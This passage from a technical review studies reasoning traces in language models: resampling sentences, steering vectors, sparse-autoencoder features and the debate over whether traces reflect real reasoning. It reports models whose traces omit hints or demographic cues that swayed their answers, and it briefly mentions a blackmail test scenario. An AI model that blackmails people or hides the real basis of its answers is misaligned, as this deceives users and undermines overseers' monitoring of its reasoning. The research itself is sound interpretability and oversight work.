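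They also tested the worry about foreign text by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or a similar thought into the traces. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled many sentences from the model at the exact point of insertion and picked one with the intended meaning. Some of these insertions eliminated blackmail altogether. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a category of sentence.

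The pattern was less clear in maths, where the model ignored 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of those it had generated itself. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

The same approach could improve the tests of technique notes. In the invented example, a researcher could have the model write 100 different notes for one of the 400 problems. Suppose 40 of them get the label "work backwards", and 30 of those lead to a solution that starts from the final result, compared with 18 of the other 60. That is 75% against 30%, a difference of about five standard errors. Because the problem is the same every time, only the words of the notes can explain the difference, apart from chance. But the "work backwards" notes might also be longer or more specific, so the researcher would still need to separate the effect of the category from the effects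 of other features that tend to accompany it.

### Causes that the trace leaves out

Sorting a trace into categories can reveal only what the model wrote, and something it didn't mention may have changed the answer. To test for such omissions, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model chooses B more often with the hint, they check whether its traces mention the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported that a model's written explanation can omit such an influence, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) found the same in newer models.

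Smith and Miller's objection to the 1977 word-pair experiment applies here too. The model would have given some of its B answers without the hint, so when a trace ends in B without mentioning the professor, the hint may not have affected the answer.

Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the reasoning trace doesn't mention it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and found 40 on which a hint towards a wrong answer raised that answer's frequency by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

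As researchers pasted more of the trace into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They conclude that the hint nudges many small choices along the way, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The gradual rise shows that the written text can bias the model toward the hinted answer even when the hint is absent. But the researchers selected these traces because they ended in the hinted answer, and a trace that reached the same wrong answer without any hint might produce a similar curve. Comparing the two kinds of trace would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint.

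They found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. A researcher who counted backtracking as a category would find a real difference between the two sets of traces, but nothing in the text would explain it.

Their study of job applicants found a similar indirect effect when Qwen3-8B read identical résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Traces in such tests almost never mention these traits as reasons. But on average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted statistically for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. The sentences could be part of how the bias affected the decision, even though they didn't show its source.

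### The case against reading traces as reasoning

Traces can omit things, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that readers also shouldn't assume that what a trace does contain is meaningful.

The reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rewards correct final answers and ignores the content of the trace, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to write valid steps. But if valid steps make a correct answer more likely, the training will still favour them indirectly.

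They also argue that traces sound thoughtful because the models learned from human writing. A person who writes "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but in their view a model has no internal state that could change in this way, and its next forward pass differs only in having one more token as input. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the model computes activations before it writes "aha", and later positions can attend to them. Those activations might represent the discovery of a mistake, but the word alone doesn't show whether they do.

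The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers could check every step of a model's trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Many of the training examples included a trace from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores whichever cell looks most promising. Because A\* has exact rules, a program could replay a model's trace and detect any illegal step.

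They then swapped the traces, so each training maze came with its own correct path but a trace from a different maze. A separate group of models learned from paths alone. The table shows how often each model found a correct path on the kind of maze it had trained on and on open, cave-like mazes. Wilson mazes have no loops, while Searchformer-style mazes can have them.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Same kind of maze | Cave-like mazes |
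|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid one, yet they did at least as well in every comparison here. Writing a trace before the answer clearly helped, even when the trace wasn't about the maze being solved. When only some of the training traces were swapped, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern, whether or not its content is correct.

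Models trained on correct traces also sometimes found the right path after an invalid trace. This was rare for the Wilson model, whose correct paths on Wilson mazes followed a valid trace 97.7% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the Searchformer-style model. Further reinforcement learning raised the Searchformer-style model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

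The checking program rejects a trace for a single illegal step, but a trace with one such step could still contain most of the information the model needs. Judging how closely valid traces and correct paths are related also requires knowing how often the model wrote a valid trace before a wrong path.

Kambhampati and colleagues add that trace length is a poor measure of effort. On Wilson mazes, the lengths of the Wilson model's traces closely tracked the lengths A\* needed (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02. The same model solved only five of 100 grids with open space between start and goal, and it often filled its whole input limit with search steps. A category such as "long deliberation" might therefore reflect how unfamiliar a problem is rather than how hard it is.

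They claim only that traces don't have to be meaningful, which leaves open that some are. They also exempt research into how intermediate text helps the model, and cite *Thought Anchors* as an example.

### Tasks that need written steps

These were small models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle, but Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a much larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, and report largely consistent results. Kambhampati and colleagues describe another experiment, with Llama and Qwen models, in which training on incorrect traces with correct answers gave better results on factual questions than training on correct traces.

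A better reply is that the swapped traces show only that a model can learn to do well without writing relevant steps, not that a model which does write relevant steps ignores them. Two models could perform equally well, one by using the steps it writes and the other by working out the answer without them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that when a task is hard enough, a standard transformer has to use its written text as working memory. If the task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than one forward pass can perform, the text has to carry the information the model needs to continue, so it can't be irrelevant to the problem.

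The maze results are compatible with this. If the swapped traces carried no information about the maze, the models must have found the paths without written search steps, so such steps would be useful but not necessary for these mazes. The extra tokens may have let the models do more parallel computation, as counting "1 2 3" might have done for Claude Opus 4.5.

It is hard to know which tasks are difficult enough that a model needs its trace, since nobody can easily tell how many sequential operations a trained model uses in one pass. Work by He and colleagues found that at least some models rely on their traces for competition maths, but the necessary information could be in the numbers alone rather than in remarks such as "let me double-check".

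The sceptics have therefore shown that a trace can help without being valid or relevant, while the resampling studies have shown that particular sentences change the answers of some models trained in the usual way. To connect these findings, researchers could take the maze model trained on correct traces, replace its trace with one from another maze just before it writes the path, and see whether the path changes. If it did, that model would be using the content of its trace, even though the model trained on swapped traces had learned to solve mazes without relevant traces. If the path stayed the same, even a model that writes mostly valid steps would not be using them.

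## Looking for a category in the model's activations

Swapping notes and resampling sentences can show that a model uses a certain kind of text, but not what happens inside the model when it does. To test the fourth claim, that some internal state varies with the label, researchers need the activations. Some label the text first, then look for a matching difference in the activations. Others group the activations first, then look for what the sentences in each group have in common.

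### From labels to a direction

Suppose a researcher records one activation for each of the 400 invented technique notes, at the note's last token and at a fixed layer. Of these activations, 128 come from notes labelled "work backwards". A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a label off activations. A common kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

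$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels. With thousands of weights and only 400 notes, a probe could fit the labels perfectly by chance, so only its accuracy on notes left out of training is informative. That accuracy also has to exceed 68%, the score of a probe that always answers "no".

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. For an intervention, researchers often compute the *difference of means*:

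$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{j \in D_-} h_j$$

$D_+$ is the set of activations with the label and $D_-$ the set without it. If the labelled activations averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 1), $u$ would be (2, 0). The researcher then adds this direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction. A direction $u$ used this way is called a *steering vector*. If adding $u$ makes the behaviour more common on new problems and subtracting it makes the behaviour less common, the direction has some causal influence on what the model writes.

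The choice of $D_-$ can determine what the vector represents. In one version of the invented example, 200 of the 400 problems gave a final result and asked for the starting value. These problems produced 120 of the 128 "work backwards" notes (94%), but only 80 of the other 272 notes (29%). A difference of means over all the notes might then mostly separate the two kinds of problem. Comparing the 120 labelled notes with the 80 others from the same kind of problem would remove most of that difference.

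### Steering four behaviours

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to reasoning traces in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (June 2025). They read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and drew up a list of six behaviours: initialising (rephrasing the task), deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking (abandoning the current approach for another). They used GPT-4o to label the behaviours.

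The researchers worked with distilled models, smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. On 100 tasks, five distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for five models without this training. The distilled models also used a larger share of their sentences for backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples. Both groups used similar shares for initialising and deduction, so the researchers didn't try to steer those two.

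For the other four behaviours, they used 500 tasks and three distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over the opening tokens of each labelled passage and the token just before it, from which the model predicts the passage's first token. They subtracted the average over the whole dataset to get a vector for each behaviour. For each layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the next token's probabilities, and they picked the layer with the largest effect, skipping early layers whose vectors closely resembled those of particular tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they picked layer 12 of 32 for every behaviour.

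On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally made the corresponding behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent. One task asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the "adding knowledge" vector added, the 14-billion-parameter model stated that a deck has four suits and explained why combinations matter when cards aren't replaced, which it hadn't done in the opening of its original answer.

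Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels both to compute the vectors and to measure their effects, and they acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages. In their sample annotation, of a riddle about a map, the backtracking label is given to a sentence that begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" and then refines the previous guess. If GPT-4o tends to label any sentence with "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only makes the model write "Wait" would appear to increase backtracking.

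The vectors weren't fully separate either. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It was low for most pairs, but moderate and positive for the uncertainty and backtracking vectors. Because of the steering results, the researchers still regard these two as different mechanisms. But two overlapping directions could feed the same later process, and adding one vector also adds part of the other.

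### The same direction in two models

A steering vector's effect depends on how the rest of the model uses it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. It compares a *base model*, Llama-3.1-8B, with a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training it further. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking. The researchers then ran both models on these traces and computed a difference of means from each at layer 10.

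The activations came from before the backtracking began. The best results came from positions 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. The model hasn't written the word "Wait" at that point, so the vector is less likely to merely record that word.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the distilled model backtrack more, by about the same amount, but neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the direction already stood for something in the base model, perhaps a more abstract concept, and that the later training taught the model to respond to it by backtracking.

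So "backtracking" would be the wrong name for this direction in the base model, where it doesn't cause backtracking. In the distilled model, the direction looks more like an input to backtracking than the process itself.

To measure backtracking, the researchers counted the share of words in a trace that were "wait" or "hmm". They also checked sentences with "wait" against GPT-4o's labels. In traces generated without steering, GPT-4o labeled 63% of those sentences as backtracking. At the strongest steering setting, it labeled only 48% that way, so some of the extra "waits" may not have marked a change of approach. GPT-4o's labels are imperfect, since it sometimes labeled backtracking as "uncertainty estimation". The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the sentences identified by the word count to be real backtracking.

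The study also compared the backtracking vector with other interventions, a check that most steering studies would benefit from. Adding the average activation, amplifying the existing activation, or using vectors for deduction or initialising had much less effect. Random noise noticeably raised the frequency of "Wait", though less than the vector did, and the text stayed coherent. The noise may have disrupted the model's calculations and caused real mistakes that it then detected, or the model may just often write "Wait" when its activations are unusual. Either way, an increase in "Wait" after an intervention isn't enough to identify a backtracking direction.

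The researchers also checked whether the vector directly raised the score of words like "wait". They multiplied it by the matrix that converts the model's last activation into token scores. The layer-10 vector from the base model didn't favour those words. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered the model less well.

The direction was also a poor probe for backtracking. It was present throughout ordinary text, including places with no backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked where it was absent. Steering had little effect until it reached a moderate strength. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They tested only this one pair of models.

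### Letting the activations propose the categories

All of this depends on someone deciding beforehand that backtracking is a category. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set. An encoder first computes a strength for each direction, and a decoder then adds the directions up:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

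ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a direction, called a *feature*, and $z_i$ is its strength in this activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. $S(z)$ can be the number of non-zero strengths, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so researchers often use the sum of the strengths instead. They can also drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

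The activation for "Wait, she halves it too" might be 2.1 times one feature plus 0.8 times another. Although the features come from the activations, a person or a model names the first one by reading the sentences on which it is strongest.

An SAE usually has far more features than an activation has entries, but Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) allowed only 5 to 50 in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, so that the SAE would sort sentences into a few broad groups. They collected 430,122 sentences that reasoning models had written on exam questions in many subjects, averaged the activations over each sentence, and let each sentence use at most three features. For each feature, OpenAI's o4-mini then read 200 sentences and wrote a title and description.

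To choose the number of features and the layer, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini grade each set of categories on three qualities: whether it could sort sentences using the descriptions, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how different the descriptions were from one another. These scores narrowed the choice, but large sets often scored well too, so the researchers also chose a stopping rule. They looked for the "elbow", the point after which extra categories added little, and put it at 10 to 20. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the published list has 10 categories from layer 20, while a check on the stability of the model's features used 15 from layer 16.

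In that check, they trained the SAE five times from different random starting points. On average, 93.3% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This result is less convincing because the features within a single SAE may not be clearly distinct. When Venhoff and colleagues tried to measure distinctness by the cosine similarity between features, they found values near 1 in SAE after SAE, so they had GPT-4.1-mini compare the features' descriptions instead. If the features in this SAE were also that similar to each other, even mismatched ones might have passed the 0.7 threshold.

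The names depended on who wrote them. A person named the 15 groups from their sentences, without seeing o4-mini's names. Eight of the person's names matched o4-mini's, six matched partly and one didn't match. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini the reasoning step. For example, the person called one group "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini called it "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers consider o4-mini's version better for their purpose, but they had asked it for the "cognitive function" of the sentences, so it was likely to supply one.

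Some categories seem to follow the subject of the exam questions. The questions included law, and several models had a category such as "Legal Findings and Conclusions". Other categories differ in form. In the distilled model with 32 billion parameters, one category covers scientific laws stated in sentences, often after "I remember", and another covers bare formulas. A person sorting by function would probably put both under "adding knowledge".

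### Where the clusters and the human categories meet

The published descriptions allow a rough comparison between the six behaviours that people chose and the groups found in two of the same distilled models.

| Behaviour chosen by people | Nearest of 5 clusters (14-billion model) | Nearest of 15 clusters (1.5-billion model) |
|---|---|---|
| Initialising | Problem restatement | Problem restatement; summarising problem details |
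| Deduction | Numeric computation; conditional reasoning | Algebraic transformation; numeric computation; stating intermediate results; intermediate legal conclusions |
| Adding knowledge | Recall of domain knowledge | Invoking known equations; recalling background knowledge |
| Testing examples | Conditional reasoning | Suggesting possibilities; proposing possible explanations |
| Estimating uncertainty | Metacognitive markers | Acknowledging uncertainty |
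| Backtracking | Metacognitive markers | Re-evaluation signals |

Restating the problem and recalling knowledge are categories in the text that match clusters in the activations well. Deduction splits into several clusters, which suggests that the label was too broad. Backtracking matches least well. When the activations are divided into five clusters, it shares one with "Let me think" and "Hmm". With fifteen, the closest cluster consists of brief interruptions such as "Wait, but", whether or not the model then changes its approach.

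The two columns don't show that the models differ, because the five clusters come from layer 38 of 48 and the fifteen from layer 4 of 28, and a larger set can make finer distinctions. Neither list has a category for working backwards. We shouldn't expect one, because working backwards takes several sentences, and a method that averages over one sentence at a time would group the steps under computation. For the technique notes, the researcher would have to cluster whole notes rather than single sentences.

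Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, studied the boundary around backtracking more directly. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on activations from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, taking one activation per step of its answers to 500 maths problems. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and the researchers identified the features most active on each kind.

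Features for reflection and backtracking occupied compact regions of a two-dimensional map, while features for other steps were spread out. The team then scored how much closer each feature was to its own group than to another. By this measure, reflection and backtracking were only modestly separated from each other but much more strongly separated from the other steps, especially in the later layers.

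This fits the overlap between uncertainty and backtracking in the earlier steering study, and the merged "metacognitive markers" group. These models may separate re-checking a step from abandoning a plan much less than people do. But all three results come from small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they may reflect habits learned from R1. The spread of "Other" could also come solely from the variety of what it includes, from arithmetic to recall.

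GPT-5 may have labeled the steps by their wording. It received each step without its context, and a simple list of phrases matched its labels on more than 85% of steps. The list counted "Wait" and "make sure" as reflection, and "Alternatively" and "another approach" as backtracking. If most steps were "other", some of the agreement with GPT-5 would be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also give a proof that an SAE can recover the true behaviour directions, up to their order and scale. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few such directions plus a little noise. They checked related conditions on the SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of a few directions by design, so the check can't confirm that the model's activations have this form.

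### Steering a base model with the clusters

The clustering study then tested whether a base model already has the abilities that these categories name. The base model writes the text, and a reasoning model processes the same text. When an SAE on the reasoning model's activations detects a category, the software adds the matching steering vector to the base model. The researchers trained these vectors separately, rather than using the SAE's own features, to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence.

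In the first version of the study, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported these percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models' scores that steering closed.

| Reasoning model | Base model alone | Base model steered | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7% |
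| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

The best result, with QwQ-32B, came from steering only 12% of tokens. The researchers take this as evidence that base models can already do the steps and that training mainly teaches them when to do each one. They argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to contain the answers to hundreds of problems. But QwQ-32B is the only reasoning model in the table that wasn't distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The evidence is weaker for the four distilled models, where steering closed between 3.5% and 60.4% of the gap.

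The researchers' own controls suggest that the categories play a smaller role than the total gain in accuracy implies. Alongside the category vectors, they used a general vector trained on random stretches of reasoning traces, which seems to capture style, such as fuller explanations. With QwQ-32B, the general vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, and the full method reached 84.4%, so 13.4 of the 21 points came without any category vector. The other 7.6 points are about three standard errors on 500 problems. They disappeared almost entirely when the researchers activated categories at random (77.8%) or replaced the category vectors with random ones (77.2%), which is good evidence that both the directions and the timing matter.

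Besides determining when to steer, the reasoning model also helped select the tokens. At each step, the software tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. The last two rows of the table use the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but its scores in those rows differ by 4 points, so small gains shouldn't carry much weight.

A revised version changed the procedure by giving the base model a bare question-and-answer prompt, to avoid encouraging reasoning, and using a small network to set the steering strength. Most of the steering in that version had little to do with checking or changing course. On MATH500, "Problem Restatement" accounted for 82% of the steered positions with the distilled 14-billion-parameter model. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, the most frequent category was "Performing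 Calculations". In a published example with that model, the steered base model first arrived at a maximum of 1, remarked that this seemed too low, tried other values and reached the correct answer, 17. None of the six categories that triggered steering in that answer was for checking. The remark may have come from the general change in how the model wrote, or from steps that happened to expose the error. Either way, a category's name wasn't a reliable guide to what steering with it would do.

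### Writing "wait" and finding an error

These experiments support the fourth claim for some broad categories. A direction computed from labelled passages changed how often the behaviour appeared on new tasks, so something in the activations corresponds to the label. Separate tests are needed to determine how far it corresponds to the wording alone.

Steering experiments support only part of the fifth claim. They show that adding a direction at the strength tested is enough to produce certain text in that model. They don't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody adds it, or that the direction is part of the process the label names.

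Zhang and colleagues averaged the features specific to reflection and changed how much of the resulting direction was in the activation at the end of each step. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps without intervention. Amplifying the direction raised this to as many as 166.9. If the model depended on the direction to reflect, removing all of it from the activation should have eliminated most reflection steps, but 73.6 remained. Subtracting 1.5 times that amount lowered the number to 58.6.

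The researchers intervened on features from the final layer, after which the model only converts the activation into token scores. A change there can't alter any earlier search for mistakes. It can make "Wait" more or less likely to open the next step, and the rest follows once the model takes its own output as input.

In their published example, the model converted the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It wrote two reflection steps with the direction reduced, four without intervention and six with the direction amplified. It gave the same correct answer each time, and there was no error for it to find.

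Another vector, optimised to make the model more certain of its next token, cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. A real loss could go unnoticed with so few questions, but the result doesn't suggest that most of the missing steps had been catching mistakes.

A researcher testing for a process that finds errors has to control whether an error is present. In an invented example, a model continues 200 traces with a mistake planted in the last line, such as "2x + 6 = 11" for Mia's problem, and 200 with a correct last line. Without steering, it writes "wait" after 120 of the mistakes and 20 of the correct lines. With steering, it writes "wait" after 180 of the mistakes and 160 of the correct lines. The vector raises the number of "waits" from 140 to 340 but lowers the share that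 follow a mistake from 86% to 53%. Such a vector would make the model write "wait" more often without making it better at distinguishing mistakes from correct lines.

The researcher needs to test the two links separately for the technique notes. To test whether the "work backwards" direction helps produce such notes, the researcher can add its vector while the model writes notes for new problems. To test whether the model uses the direction when it reads a note, the researcher can leave the note unchanged and subtract the vector from the activations at the note's positions while the model solves the problem. In the earlier invented comparison, 90 of 128 solutions started from the final result when the model saw a "work backwards" note, and 50 did when it saw a note of another category. If subtracting the vector lowered the 90 only to 85, the direction would account for about an eighth of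 the difference, and the model would be getting most of the note's advice in some other way.

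## Checking that an internal feature tracks more than wording

Notes that describe the same method tend to share words. Most of the 128 invented notes labelled "work backwards" would contain "backwards", "undo" or "reverse". A probe trained on the labels, or a single SAE feature, could tell these notes from the rest by detecting those words. The model has to represent the words it reads, so a successful probe is unsurprising even if the model has no internal state for the method itself.

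### Features chosen by ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, began their search for reasoning features with words typical of reasoning traces. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, listed the words that were much more frequent in the traces, dropped those common in books, and picked ten from the rest. They treat words like "perhaps" as signs of uncertainty, "alternatively" as a sign of exploration and "however" as a sign of reflection.

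They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of a distilled 8-billion-parameter model and gave each feature a *ReasonScore*:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\,0.7} \; - \; \frac{\mu_i(\neg R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg R)}$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ near the ten words (from two tokens before each word to three after), and $\mu_i(\neg R)$ is its average strength everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one. A feature with 0.5% of the total strength near the words and 0.1% elsewhere would score 0.004 if $H_i$ is 1 and −0.001 if $H_i$ is 0.

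Galichin and colleagues read the text on which the 200 top-scoring features were active. They judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and could not confidently classify the others. Because features score higher when they are active near the ten words, the score can't show whether a feature detects doubt or only the words used to express it.

They offer two further kinds of evidence, the first of which is steering. Amplifying the best feature raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems out of 30. The largest gain on MATH-500 was 2.2 points, but they had also used MATH-500 to choose which features to test further. Traces often became longer, by up to 20.5%. On the polar-coordinates problem that Zhang and colleagues also used, steering lengthened the trace from about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens and left the answer unchanged. A feature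 that only made the model write "perhaps" more often could have all these effects, because the model continues from whatever it has written.

The second kind of evidence is harder to explain by wording. The researchers trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the 46 features. They found none. After they trained the SAE further on the base model's activations for reasoning traces, they found matches for 4%. When they used both the traces and the reasoning model, they found matches for 51% or 60%, depending on the order of the steps. The base model had processed the same words, so features that simply detect words should have appeared there too. But the method missed at least 40% even in the final stage, where all 46 should have been present, so it may also have missed some in the base model.

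### Inserting words and rewriting the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the wording. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text. It should stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". And it should remain active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

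To find candidates for the first criterion, they took 1,000 reasoning traces and 1,000 passages of general text, and cut each to 64 tokens. They recorded every feature's highest strength in each text and ranked the features by *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

If a feature averaged 5 on reasoning and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, $d$ would be 0.8, a large effect by convention. They kept up to 100 features in each of 22 configurations, which combined six models with different layers, sets of traces and ranking methods.

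For the second criterion, they found the tokens on which each candidate feature was most active and inserted a few into ordinary text, usually three in a text of 64 tokens. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them, and classed each feature by its strongest response. A feature with a $d$ of at least 0.2 counted as at least weakly driven by tokens.

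Features that didn't respond went on to the third test, up to 20 per configuration. Gemini 3 Pro read the examples on which a feature was strongest, guessed what the feature detected, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the guess, which counted against the feature if the feature's strength exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning examples. The second was a paraphrase of the reasoning, which counted against the feature if the feature's strength fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round until three of each had counted against the feature or ten rounds had passed.

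In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to inserted tokens. Gemini examined 248 of the remaining features and classified none as genuine. It also rejected all 126 it examined in the other eight configurations.

A researcher could easily have misnamed one feature of Gemma-3-4B "inverse operations", because one of its strongest examples was a solution that set out to "undo the addition of 5" in an equation. The feature also activated strongly on a passage about painting a room, with words like "first", "initially" and "then", and did not activate on a paraphrase that solved the same equation by subtracting 5.

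### Why sparse features might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. They suppose that the activation for a reasoning passage has two parts. One is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", with strength $a$. The other contains everything that varies between passages, such as phrasing and the division into steps. Its overall strength is $b$, spread evenly and at random over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE has a feature for every direction, so it could reproduce the activation perfectly if there were no penalty for using many features.

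With a penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of the strengths, the SAE does best by reducing each strength by $\lambda/2$ and dropping any that are smaller than that. If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the reduction is 0.1, so the cue's strength falls only from 1 to 0.9. But if the varied part is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is about 0.1, so the SAE drops roughly two thirds of these directions and shrinks the others.

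The theorem limits how much of the varied part survives on average, measured by the sum of its squared strengths:

$$\text{share recovered} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For 100 directions and $\lambda/b = 0.2$, $u$ is 1 and the limit is about 48%. For 900 directions, $u$ is 3 and the limit is about 0.3%. The true shares are lower, about 15% and 0.04% by an exact formula in the proof. The cue's strength stays at 0.9 in both cases.

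The result assumes that the cue is the only thing all the reasoning passages share. If the language model also had one stable direction for "I have just found an error", the SAE would keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". So the theorem explains why an SAE would favour cue words if reasoning varies in this way, but it gives no evidence that reasoning does vary in this way. Ma and colleagues describe their theoretical model as simplified and its value as motivational.

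### How much the study rules out

The range of 45% to 90% includes small effects. Across the 14 main configurations, 74% of the candidates responded at least weakly, but only 44% showed a large effect. The figures also vary between models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 1% or 2% of candidates showed a large effect. Across all 22 configurations, the share that responded at all ranged from 43% to 96%.

Classing a feature by its largest effect across eight methods biases the results toward token-driven behaviour. With 500 texts in each group, chance would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2, even in eight attempts, but using the largest effect could move borderline features up a class. More seriously, Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts with untouched ones and report no comparison with texts that had random words inserted. A feature that responds to any odd interruption would therefore appear to respond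 to its own typical words.

A feature's response to a typical word isn't always a fault. A reader who sees "Wait" can reasonably guess that the writer is about to reconsider. A model might represent that expectation, and a feature for it should become stronger at "Wait" even in an unlikely place.

Paraphrases are a better test, but some of the published ones changed more than the wording. In the original passages, the model often planned in the first person, with phrases like "First, I need to". Many of the paraphrases explained the solution instead, so a feature for deciding what to do next might correctly be inactive on them. Some of the "non-reasoning" texts also involved decisions, such as working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. It is harder to explain why one feature was strongly active on both maths explanations and an apology for forgetting a date.

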